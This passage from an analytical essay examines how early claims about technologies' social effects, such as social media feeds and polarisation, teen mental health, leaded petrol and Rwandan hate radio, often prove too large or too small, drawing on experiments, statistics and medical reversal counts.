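| Gives priority to issues Republicans care about | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. The last row may explain the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. People still see posts from accounts they follow after they switch the algorithm off, so its influence can continue. Researchers who only tested switching it off would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that it had never had one.

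This is a plausible explanation for the null results at Meta, but Gauthier and colleagues can't be sure of it, because people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently from people who don't. The direction of the effect is also specific to X in 2023, when its algorithm favoured conservative posts. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported.

Two experiments did change affective polarisation, using browser extensions that rearranged people's feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in Science in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees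 colder. Each change equals about three years of the national trend in affective polarisation, although the uncertainty ranges nearly include zero.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five gentler algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. Polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. That is a quarter of the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Both extensions used rankings that researchers had designed. The results therefore show that the choice of posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents, but not that the companies' own algorithms have polarised Americans.

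### One feed among millions

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would leave out much of what critics are worried about. Suppose a person's level of polarisation depends on two things:

polarisation = a × (own feed) + b × (everyone else's feeds)

A platform can affect a person's polarisation directly, through what they see on it (a), and indirectly, through living among other people who use it (b). An experiment that changes some people's feeds compares them with a group living in the same country, with the same neighbours, politicians and newspapers. Because b is the same for both groups, it cancels out, and the experiment measures only a, while the platform's total effect is a + b. If a were 0.01 standard deviations and b were 0.20, the experiment would show almost no effect even though the platform had added about ten years' worth of polarisation.

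Several things could make b large. Politicians may say angrier things because anger spreads well online, and everyone then hears them on television. Someone who deleted Facebook in September 2020 could still hear a rumour about stolen ballots from a cousin who hadn't. Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everyone, because people would change what they post to suit the new ranking. Five weeks without Facebook also cannot undo the effects of using it for ten years.

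None of this is evidence that b is large. It could be zero, or negative if social media also help people understand each other. The best reason to doubt that social media are the main cause of polarisation is that the American trend began at least 25 years before Facebook. The platforms could still have sped it up.

Filter bubbles do not seem to radicalise people within a few months, but a feed algorithm can shift political opinions, at least on X. It is still unclear how the platforms have affected whole democracies, and it was premature to clear them of blame on the basis of the 2020 experiments.

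### Teenagers and mental health

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case that social media harms adolescents in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. Depression among American teenagers more than doubled in the decade or so after 2010, as smartphones and Instagram became part of their daily lives, and mental health also worsened in several other countries. Haidt blames lost sleep, broken attention, addiction and less time with friends in person. He also argues that teenagers are trapped, because a girl who quits Instagram on her own is cut off from the friends who stay. His claim is therefore largely about the effect on teenagers as a group.

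The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in Nature, wrote that researchers had spent years looking for effects as large as Haidt suggests and had found a mixture of small associations and none. Teenagers who are already unhappy may also use social media more. In a 2019 paper based on surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being (a correlation of about 0.06), and that eating potatoes regularly had nearly as strong an association.

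Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that such figures combine social media with television and games, and girls with boys. They found a stronger association between social media and poor mental health among girls. The objection is fair, but a stronger correlation can come from unhappy girls spending more time online. Comparisons of heavy and light users also miss any harm that affects both groups, such as a general decline in meeting friends after school.

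A natural experiment avoids some of these problems. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages over the next two years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Because students at the same college got access together, the estimate includes some of the effects they had on each other, which trials on separate individuals leave out.

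The effect is large enough to matter but too small to explain Haidt's trend. Suppose mental health follows a bell curve and the worst-off 10 per cent of students count as depressed. A shift of 0.085 standard deviations would raise that share to 11.6 per cent. Doubling the original 10 per cent to 20 would take a shift of 0.44, about five times as large. But Facebook in 2005 had no endless video feed and people did not carry it on their phones, and the students were older than the children Haidt is most concerned about. Today's platforms could be several times as harmful to a thirteen-year-old, or less harmful.

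Trials of giving up social media have found benefits of a similar size. A 2018 trial by Allcott, Braghieri and others found that four weeks without Facebook improved adults' well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. In the 2020 election experiment, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. Rearranging the feed seems to do less, since neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found any effect on well-being. All these trials studied adults, and they removed one person at a time. If Haidt is right about the trap, they could underestimate the benefit of everyone leaving together.

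There is decent evidence that social media do some harm to some young people's mental health. Whether they caused most of the rise in teenage depression remains an open question, and there is no direct evidence of an effect that large.

### A verdict in Los Angeles and a ban in Australia

Courts are already deciding cases while the larger question remains open. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Meta appealed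 in July, and YouTube has also appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The verdict upholds the charge in one case, at least for now. It concerns what happened to one woman and how the companies behaved, so we can learn very little from it about how much of the national rise in depression is due to social media. A small average effect would not show that the jury was wrong, because social media could still severely harm a few people.

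An Australian law comes closer to testing Haidt's claim. Since December 2025 it has required major platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. In principle this removes a whole group of friends at once, which no trial had done. However, three months after the ban began, more than 85 per cent of the under-16s in a study that followed 408 adolescents were still using restricted platforms, many through their own accounts. The study, published in the British Medical Journal and described in Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), found that daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15. Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026) covers a later report that found no statistically significant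 change in children's use of AI chatbots, which they might have turned to instead.

These evaluations measure whether children obeyed the ban, not whether their mental health improved. With so few leaving, any effect on mental health would be very hard to detect. Suppose 15 per cent of under-16s stopped using social media and each improved by 0.1 standard deviations. The average for the whole age group would improve by only 0.015 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 70,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that in a simple two-group comparison.

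Researchers would also need a suitable comparison group, but Australia's ban covers the whole country. Australians who have just turned 16 are the obvious choice, but many of their friends are 15, so a ban that worked would affect the 16-year-olds too. Unless enforcement improves, unchanged rates of depression among Australian teenagers would be poor evidence that social media are harmless.

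## Why do first attributions go wrong?

People misjudged television, Twitter and the pill for different reasons, but a fairly short list of mistakes covers most of these cases. Many of the mistakes are faulty comparisons. Others come from the statistics of small studies, or from what people stand to gain by a dramatic answer. Most can make an effect look either larger or smaller than it is, so knowing that first attributions are unreliable does not tell us whether a particular one is too high or too low.

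### The wrong comparison

French doctors began vaccinating against smallpox in 1800, and half a century later a writer called Hector Carnot blamed vaccination for adult deaths. His evidence was that a 20-year-old man in Paris could expect to live another 37 years at the end of the eighteenth century, but only 26 by 1844 (Fressoz, 2007, *Beck Back in the 19th Century*). Carnot argued that vaccination had kept delicate children alive, who then died as young adults. He hinted that the resulting poverty had helped cause the revolution of 1848.

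His explanation is unlikely. Even if everyone whom vaccination saved had died on their twentieth birthday, they would have had to make up 30 per cent of all 20-year-olds to pull the average down from 37 to 26, and smallpox alone would probably not have killed that many. Typhoid and tuberculosis were also increasing, and some doctors thought that vaccination had simply replaced smallpox with these. But both diseases thrive in crowded cities, so the rapid growth of Paris could also explain the increase.

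When something else changes as a technology spreads, people tend to blame the technology for what gets worse and credit it for what gets better. People blamed television for a crime wave that was partly due to the baby boom, and credited the pill for delays in births and marriages that legal abortion had caused. The other change can also hide a technology's effect if it pushes in the opposite direction. Coincidences are easy to find because people usually start looking for a cause after a trend has become alarming. Twenty new technologies and twenty social trends make 400 possible pairs, and some pairs will rise together by chance.

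People who adopt a technology also tend to differ from other people before they adopt it. If unhappy people are more likely to take it up, it will look harmful, as television did in the German surveys. It will look beneficial if ambitious people are more likely to take it up, and this was one reason to doubt the early credit given to the pill. These differences can also hide an effect, as they may have in simple comparisons of Russian cities with more and fewer VK users.

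DellaVigna and La Ferrara think that researchers should disregard correlations between violent television and violent behaviour altogether, because a taste for violence probably drives both. That seems slightly too strict. A taste for violence would make television look worse than it is, so a very small correlation would still put a rough ceiling on the harm. (Only a rough one, because inaccurate surveys also shrink correlations.)

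Counting a technology's users without comparing them with the total usually makes its effect, good or bad, look larger than it is. Twitter seemed important in Iran until someone divided its users by the population. The number of Facebook users who could have seen Russian content is less alarming when compared with the number of other posts they saw. Digital activity encourages this mistake because it leaves records that a reporter in another country can read, while a conversation between neighbours leaves none. The same mistake can happen with older media. If 90 per cent of young offenders read comics, but so do 90 per cent of all children, then reading comics is not associated with offending.

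### From a small test to a whole society

In 1823 the chemist Humphry Davy warned a House of Commons enquiry into gas lighting that when the real thing is 100,000 times larger than the experiment, "it is not possible to reason with perfect confidence". Gas under pressure in miles of city pipes proved hard to control, and in the 1840s Paris lost about a quarter of its gas through leaks.

First attributions can also go wrong when researchers apply results from a laboratory, or from separate individuals, to a whole society. Laboratory studies of violent clips led to too much blame, at least in the short run, since violent films reduced assaults on the weekends when they opened. Experiments that changed one person's Facebook feed may have led to too little, because they could not measure effects the platform has on everyone at once. The original experiments need not be wrong in either case.

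Laboratory and cinema results differ partly because of substitution, since an evening at a film replaces some other activity. In an invented example, an evening at a violent film leads to 2 fights per thousand people, an evening in a bar leads to 5, and an evening at home leads to none. The film then prevents 3 fights per thousand among people who would otherwise have gone to the bar, and causes 2 per thousand among those who would have stayed at home. The film affects both groups in the same way while they watch it, so the difference comes entirely from what they would have done instead.

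DellaVigna and La Ferrara point out that a medium's measured effect also depends on whether a study captures a change in content or in how people spend their time. If a popular soap opera unexpectedly features a suicide one week, the audience is the same as usual, so any change in viewers' behaviour must come from the content. If a new soap opera keeps people at home who used to go out, the measured effect includes the effects of staying in. Two sound studies of the same medium can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Studies that ignore what a technology displaces blame it too much when the alternative was worse and give it too much credit when the alternative was nearly as good. Early historians gave railroads too much credit partly because they overlooked rivers and canals, although Fogel's correction went too far.

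### Late effects and changing targets

A slow effect is easy to miss, especially if a study looks only for changes around the time a technology arrives. The first study to compare American cities that got television early with those that got it late had this limitation. More data would not have solved that problem. In the first years of vaccination, Dr Marcus Herz argued that even 100,000 trials could not settle whether it was safe in the long run. He wanted doctors to stop vaccinating, watch the people they had already vaccinated for signs of harm over 8 or 10 years, publish the results, and then perhaps vaccinate another 100,000. He thought everyone should be vaccinated only after a generation, if all was well.

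Herz was right that a large sample doesn't make up for a short period of observation. But waiting also carried a risk, because smallpox would have kept killing children.

The possibility of delayed effects can also make a bad theory hard to refute. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, observes that people who doubt a charge against a technology regularly hear that its impact will only become clear later. Nobody can refute that claim unless the accuser says how much later. Centerwall specified the delay, which is one strength of his argument because it let other researchers check his prediction.

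Even a correct early judgment can go out of date because people adapt. The Russian state tightened its control over VK after the 2011 protests, and Meta changed Facebook's algorithm in the middle of an experiment. In *Predicting the Future of Technology and Power*, a discussion published by the Social Science Research Council, one participant says that digital optimists and pessimists both tend to be wrong because they leave out politics, economics and differences in how people behave. Early credit or blame is too large when people assume that a temporary advantage will last. But adaptation can also hide a real danger if people complain about a technology and someone then makes it safer.

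### Small studies and striking results

Suppose an app raises assaults by 2 per cent, and a study estimates this effect with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. Here, about two-thirds of the repeated studies would give an estimate between −2 and +6 per cent.

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In this example, that means at least 7.84 or at most −7.84. The true effect is only 2, so any significant estimate is either at least 3.9 times the true effect or has the wrong sign.

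If 1,000 teams ran this study honestly and without mistakes, about 72 would find a significant increase in assaults, 7 would find a significant decrease, and 921 would find nothing significant. If journals published only the significant results, readers would see 79 papers, about 9 per cent of which would report that the app reduces assaults. Every published estimate would be at least 3.9 times as large as the true effect, and the average would be 4.8 times as large.

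The method comes from *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014). Repeating the calculation as if the original study had 1,000 participants shows that larger studies do much better. The standard error halves each time the number of participants quadruples.

| Participants | Standard error | Chance of a significant result | Average exaggeration, if significant | Wrong sign, if significant |
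|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 16,000 | 1 | 52% | 1.4 times | Almost never |
| 31,000 | 0.7 | 80% | 1.1 times | Almost never |

The calculation needs an assumption about the true effect. Gelman and Carlin argue that this should come from outside the study, because the study's own estimate is in doubt. They apply the calculation to a claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of 2,972 Americans, 56 per cent of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48 per cent for other parents, a statistically significant difference. But the known influences on the sex of babies, such as the parents' age and the season of birth, seldom change the share of girls by more than 2 percentage points. If the true difference was 0.3 points, statistically significant results from this survey would be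 about 25 times too large on average, and would have the wrong sign about 40 per cent of the time.

How large a sample needs to be depends on the size of the effect researchers are looking for. Nearly 3,000 people would be plenty for measuring a large effect, but the effects of media on individuals are often tiny. The first studies of a technology are likely to be small, since few people use it yet and large surveys take years to organise. In television research, the small study of Notel found a far larger effect on aggression than the NBC data showed, though the two studies also measured different things.

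Medicine offers more systematic evidence. Ioannidis (2005) found that, among highly cited randomised trials, those whose results were contradicted or weakened by later research had been smaller than the rest. A review, Ioannidis (2008), lists many evaluations in which early studies gave inflated estimates on average, but notes that other forces can occasionally make an early estimate too low.

Publishing only significant results exaggerates effects, but small studies can also lead people to miss real ones. In the example, 921 of the 1,000 teams would find no significant effect, although the app does increase assaults. A journalist who wrote that these studies had shown the app to be safe would be wrong, because failing to find a significant effect doesn't prove there is none.

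### Why the second result may also be wrong

Once a striking claim is famous, a study that contradicts it is striking too. *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research* (2005) calls the resulting pattern the Proteus phenomenon, after the shape-changing Greek god. An extreme early finding appears, one in the opposite direction soon follows, and later studies fall between the two.

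The paper looked for this pattern in 44 sets of studies on links between genes and diseases. At the first point where it could compare results, 22 sets already included the most favourable result they would ever contain, and 10 included the least favourable. At the second point, the least favourable result appeared in 15 sets and the most favourable in 5. The paper found no such reversal in 37 sets of clinical trials.

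The likely reason is that a team that already has genetic data can test a rival's claim quickly, and controversy makes the answer attractive to editors. Trials take longer, and researchers plan them in advance. Much research on technology is more like the genetic studies, because anyone can reanalyse an existing survey of teenagers or download a million posts. The paper did not examine social science, so applying its findings to technology is partly a guess, but they are a good reason to be as suspicious of the first debunking as of the first claim. Something similar happened with Twitter in Iran, even without statistics, when some critics debunked that story and then dismissed social media's role in dangerous protests everywhere.

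### Who gains from a large effect

Companies may want people to believe in a large effect or in none, depending on what they sell. Cambridge Analytica sold influence over voters, so it exaggerated that influence. NBC, which paid for research on television and aggression, had good reason to hope its programmes were harmless. When Parisians objected in the 1820s to a gasholder ten times bigger than any in London, members of the Academy of Sciences told them an explosion was practically impossible. Fressoz notes that the academicians had helped develop the technology and that some had money in it.

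Critics also have interests. In 1954, when Americans were worried about juvenile delinquency, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published a book arguing that comics contributed to children's maladjustment. Senator Estes Kefauver, who hoped to become president, enlisted his help for congressional hearings. According to Oxford University Press (2015), the hearings were biased, Wertham used false statistics, and Kefauver may have conspired to discredit moderate witnesses, including two librarians who thought comics were basically harmless.

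A dispute about a dangerous technology gives journalists new stories as each side responds. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) describes the mass media as typically both the main drivers and the main beneficiaries of public alarm. Orben points out that researchers benefit too, because studying a technology people fear brings funding, prestige and attention, and that governments commission such research partly to reassure the public. This gives scientists a reason to keep studying a question, though not necessarily to favor a particular answer.

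Interests explain why people so often make large claims of credit or blame, but they are weak evidence about whether a particular claim is true. NBC had an obvious motive, for example, but its study's data were good enough for independent researchers to challenge its conclusion.

A single named cause is attractive even to people with nothing to gain. A technology has a name, an arrival date and often an owner, so people can write headlines about it, sue its owner or ban it, which they can't do with a mixture of family breakdown, alcohol and a rising number of young men. Blaming a technology also suits politicians, because restricting comics is easier than reducing poverty. Wertham believed that violence among the young reflected wider social problems, and the historian James Gilbert, whom Oxford University Press cites, suggests that he used comics to draw attention to them. If so, he found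 that the public would listen more readily to an argument about comics than to one about society, and most people remembered only what he said about comics.

Orben connects this preference with technological determinism, the belief that technology is the main cause of social change and that society has little power over it. She cites a study in which 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. Enthusiasts and alarmists often share this belief. They disagree about whether the force is good or bad, but both assume it affects everyone in much the same way, which leads them to give technology too much credit or too much blame.

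### Research that starts again

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared many of them to alcoholics. Those who listened and watched most were more nervous, slept and ate worse, and had poorer general health. Few parents today would worry about a child who liked radio plays, but recent articles about smartphones describe their effects on children in much the same terms.

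Orben describes a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", named after the figure in Greek myth who had to push a boulder up a hill forever because it always rolled back down. The cycle begins when people become worried about a new technology and connect it with an existing problem among the young. Politicians then take up the cause and ask scientists for a solution. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start from scratch. Before they can agree on an answer, another technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

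Research on each new technology follows a similar course. Researchers first treat the technology as one thing and children as one group, and ask whether radio causes anxiety or smartphones cause depression. Later they ask which children are affected and by which content, and whether anxious children might simply use the technology more. By 1933 researchers were already examining whether the effects of films depended on a child's age, sex and experience. Much of that knowledge was of little use when television came along, because nobody had built it into a theory that covered both. First attributions keep going wrong in the same ways because researchers start each time with the broadest question, which is the most exposed to confounding.

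Her account also suggests that panics often end for reasons other than evidence. People stopped worrying about radio because they had started worrying about comics and television. An old charge may therefore look refuted when people merely lost interest in it.

The cycle is a useful description, but Orben assembled it from well-known panics and did not test it on a representative set of technologies. She also takes part in the current dispute, and a reader who accepts the comparison with radio will naturally be less worried about social media. Nor does research start again completely with each technology, since methods have carried over better than theories. Economists who used the staggered arrival of Facebook at American colleges applied much the same idea as a team that had used the staggered arrival of television in American cities forty years before.

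### When "panic" is the mistake

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in 1972 with a study of exaggerated alarm about fights between two youth groups, mods and rockers, in English seaside towns. Garland, who admires the idea, complains that calling a reaction merely a moral panic has become a standard move in public argument. This lets people dismiss a worry without examining it.

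The word "panic" implies that the alarm is out of proportion to the danger, so anyone who uses it needs to know how large the danger is, which is often what the two sides disagree about. Scholars of panics also often explain an outcry by some deeper anxiety, such as a fear of social change. This is itself a causal attribution, often made without a counterfactual, and Garland accepts the criticism that these scholars frequently fail to show that the anxiety existed or that it caused the outcry.

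Buckingham and Jensen (2012), in *Beyond 'Media Panics'*, question whether research on fears about children and media can claim to be the rational side of the debate. They also call its history "presentist", meaning that it judges people in the past by what we believe now. Fears of radio are easy to laugh at because we know that the children turned out all right, but parents in 1935 did not know that. Nor does a later generation's lack of concern prove that radio did no harm.

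The insult "technophobe" has a similar effect. Dekeyser's *"Technophobe!" A Short History of An Insult* traces it to a 1946 book in which the journalist Henry Hazlitt attacked trade unions that were trying to protect jobs from automation. Hazlitt said that consistent technophobes would want men to carry freight from New York to Chicago on their backs. His argument answers someone who objects to all machinery, but not a worker who asks who will pay for the loss of a particular job. Dekeyser complains more broadly that the label treats an argument as a psychological defect, so nobody has to reply to it.

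People with a stake in a new technology can benefit from labelling fears about it a moral panic. Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper stories about the dangers of things like bicycles and lifts, acknowledges support from organisations that want to defend technological progress. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cited it in an essay that called current fears about artificial intelligence a panic. The stories show that confident predictions of disaster can be wrong. But a collection of fears that now look foolish cannot be used to estimate how often fears are foolish, because it leaves out warnings that proved right, such as the early ones about asbestos.

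Some fears look foolish later only because people acted on them. Fressoz argues that what historians call resistance to progress made technologies safer in every case he studied. This gives too much credit to Carnot, whose statistics about vaccination did not support his conclusion, but it is much more convincing for the soda factories around Marseilles, whose acid fumes damaged vines and olive trees for miles in the early nineteenth century. In the 1820s about a tenth of all civil cases in the courts of Marseilles and Aix were against chemical manufacturers, and a large landowner could win as much as 80,000 francs. Pollution became so expensive that a manufacturer in the village of Septêmes dug tunnels half a mile long through the chalk hills to absorb the acid. If the vines then recovered, a later visitor could easily have concluded that the landowners had complained without cause. But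 the tunnels stayed in use only while local people were ready to sue, and factories elsewhere went on polluting.

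## Do most first attributions reverse?

Television, Twitter, the railroads and the pill are well-known cases partly because researchers later overturned or revised the first verdict on each. A first verdict that turns out to be right makes a duller story, so we can't use a list of reversals to estimate how common they are.

Suppose later research reverses 100 of 1,000 first verdicts on technologies. If writers retell half of the reversals but only one in twenty of the other 900 cases, readers will hear of 50 reversals and 45 verdicts that held. Just over half of the cases they know will be reversals, although the true rate is one in ten.

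The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has the opposite selection bias from Pessimists Archive. It gathers mostly warnings that governments ignored and that proved right, so it is no better for estimating how often alarm is justified.

To count reversals fairly, someone would have to list claims before the answers were known and then track every one. Nobody seems to have done this for the social effects of technologies.

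### Thirty-one health alarms

The closest evidence concerns health. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a list of public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University later checked how the warnings in 31 of them had turned out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not.

Lawless made this list while many of the disputes were still open, so he could not have picked cases for their surprising endings. But the list has only 31 cases. Even if they were a random sample of such alarms, the true share of valid warnings could be anywhere from about 41 to 74 per cent. Claims about health are also easier to check than claims about society, because scientists can test a chemical on rats.

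Mazur found that warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were less likely to be true if they came when the news was already full of other health scares, but the amount of press coverage a warning received made no difference to how likely it was to be true. These are only tendencies. Rachel Carson, whose warnings about the pesticide DDT helped create the modern environmental movement, was a writer without a research post, and her book appeared soon after a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

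Social effects are probably harder to judge than health effects. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts did hardly better than anyone else. Forecasting is harder than assigning blame to a technology already in use, but both require working out how a technology affects society.

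### What medicine has counted

Medicine has better counts of how often early claims hold up. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, examined 49 studies of treatments, published in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 and each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that a treatment worked. He compared those claims with other studies of the same question that were of similar or larger size, or better designed. These studies contradicted 7 of the 45 claims, found a much smaller or more limited benefit for another 7, and confirmed 20. Nobody had properly retested the other 11.

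Claims from studies without randomisation failed or shrank far more often, in 5 of 6 cases compared with 9 of 39 for randomised trials. One of the six studies followed 48,470 women and credited hormone therapy after the menopause with preventing heart disease, but randomised trials later found that the therapy increased the risk. Women who chose hormone therapy were probably healthier to begin with. But six studies are too few to give a precise rate, and a true rate of 50 per cent would be compatible with the result.

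In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) identified 396 treatments and other practices already in use that a trial then showed to be no better than what came before, or than doing less. One was using a wearable fitness tracker to lose weight. In a trial of 470 adults on a diet and exercise programme, those with a tracker lost 3.5 kg in two years and those without one lost 5.9 kg.

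Some of the same researchers also worked on two similar counts. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) found 146 reversed practices in ten years of a single journal. Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, gives the number of tests they came from. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers cancer journals.

| What the researchers counted | Reversals | Out of | Share |
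|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited claims that a treatment works (Ioannidis) | 14 | 45 | 31% |
| The same, leaving out claims nobody retested | 14 | 34 | 41% |
| All randomised trials in three journals (Herrera-Perez and colleagues) | 396 | 3,017 | 13% |
| The same, leaving out trials of new practices | 396 | 1,644 | 24% |
| Tests of existing practices in one journal (Prasad and colleagues) | 146 | 363 | 40% |
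| All randomised trials in cancer journals | 64 | 1,542 | 4% |
| The same, leaving out trials of new practices | 64 | 495 | 13% |

Estimates of the reversal rate therefore range from 4 to 41 per cent, depending on the field and on whether they count all trials or only trials of existing practices. The 13 and 4 per cent figures for all trials are too low because they include trials of new drugs, which cannot overturn an established practice. The figures for existing practices may be too high, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and editors may prefer a surprising result.

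Medicine may not have become more reliable since Ioannidis's study, although more recent results look better. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) repeated the exercise with 89 newer studies and stricter rules about what counts as a retest. Only 24 of the studies had been retested, and 20 of those held up. But almost all of the newer studies were trials, while Ioannidis's sample also included observational studies. When da Costa and colleagues left those out and asked only whether the later result was statistically significant, the rate was 87 per cent for both the older and the newer studies.

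### From treatments to technologies

First attributions about technology resemble the six studies without randomisation much more than they resemble the 39 trials. Many, like the claims about Twitter in Tehran, are not based on any study. They should therefore fail more often than claims from medical trials, quite possibly more than half the time.

The number of *known* reversals could still be low, because few claims about society get a good retest. Even among the most famous medical studies of 2004 to 2018, 65 of 89 had no retest that met da Costa and colleagues' rules. Social effects are harder to retest, and some charges, such as the one about long-run exposure to violent television, have stayed open for decades, neither reversed nor confirmed.

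The medical counts also mostly capture one kind of error. They start with treatments that doctors believed in and record how many failed, so they miss treatments that doctors wrongly gave up on. The newer sample contains a hint of such cases in two trials that had found no significant difference between treatments. In both cases, a larger study later found a difference, though only just. Using these counts to estimate how often people are wrong about technology would leave out technologies that were cleared of blame too early, of which leaded petrol is the best known.

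### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned the new fuel. The Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts, who had about seven months to investigate. In January 1926 they reported that they had found no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled how people made and handled it.

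The committee was more careful than those who later relied on it. It warned that longer exposure might cause chronic illness that its short study could not detect, and it asked for further research. For the next forty years the lead industry paid for most of that research, while leaded petrol spread around the world. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

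The early critics were right that lead was dangerous. Lead is chemically similar to calcium, which brain cells need in order to grow and communicate, so it does the most damage in the womb and in early childhood (reviewed in Higney, Hanley and Moro, *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, 2022). In *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning*, Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues pooled studies of lead and learning. After adjusting for confounders and for journals' tendency to publish striking results, they estimated that halving a child's blood lead would raise test scores by about 0.08 standard deviations. None of these studies was an experiment, and children exposed to lead are often poor, so some confounding may remain.

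A later and bolder claim about lead has done less well. Children who absorb lead are more aggressive and impulsive and do worse at school, and any of these could lead to crime. Some researchers credited falling lead emissions with as much as 90 per cent of the fall in violent crime. (Rising emissions would also be a rival explanation for the earlier crime wave that Centerwall blamed on television.)

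Higney and colleagues combined 542 estimates from 24 studies. They found clear signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with large effects were more likely to be published, and corrected for it statistically. Higney (2023) reports the final figures in a doctoral thesis. They imply that a 10 per cent fall in lead reduces crime by about 0.9 per cent, and that less lead in air, water and paint may explain 7 to 28 per cent of the fall in American homicide. That is a large benefit, but most of the fall must have had other causes.

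The best studies find a smaller effect still. Over the whole sample, the average partial correlation between lead and crime (the correlation that remains after holding other variables constant) was 0.16. In the 2022 draft, the average for studies with designs such as difference-in-differences or instrumental variables was only 0.01. Even an important influence on serious crime can have a tiny correlation with it, because serious crime is rare and has many causes. Suppose half of all children have high exposure to lead, and 2.3 per cent of them later commit a serious crime, compared with 2.0 per cent of the others. Lead has then raised their risk by 15 per cent, but the correlation is only 0.01. The low average in these studies is a good reason to doubt the larger estimates, but not to conclude that lead has no effect on crime.

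The warning that leaded petrol was poisonous held up, but the official reassurance did not. Lead was also said to explain most of the fall in crime, and later estimates of its share are a fraction of that. Anyone counting reversals would have to decide which of these claims was the first attribution.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Rwanda is a harder case because later evidence has both supported and weakened the early blame on radio. Between April and July 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority organised the murder of at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The radio station RTLM, which journalists called Radio Machete, had spent months vilifying Tutsi, and its presenters urged listeners on during the killing. In 2003 a United Nations tribunal convicted two of the station's founders of genocide and other crimes, although its appeals chamber overturned parts of the judgment in 2007.

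That same year the political scientist Scott Straus challenged the common view in *Politics & Society*. He examined who could hear the station and what it broadcast and when, and he interviewed people who took part in the killing. He concluded that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide, and that its broadcasts mattered only in combination with the wider violence.

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott then used Rwanda's hills as a natural experiment, since they blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby. In a 2014 paper in The Quarterly Journal of Economics, he compared how many people from each village were later prosecuted for the violence. He attributed about 10 per cent of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Militia violence also increased in villages near those with good reception. This spillover was larger than the direct effect, so interviews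 with listeners could easily have missed much of the station's influence.

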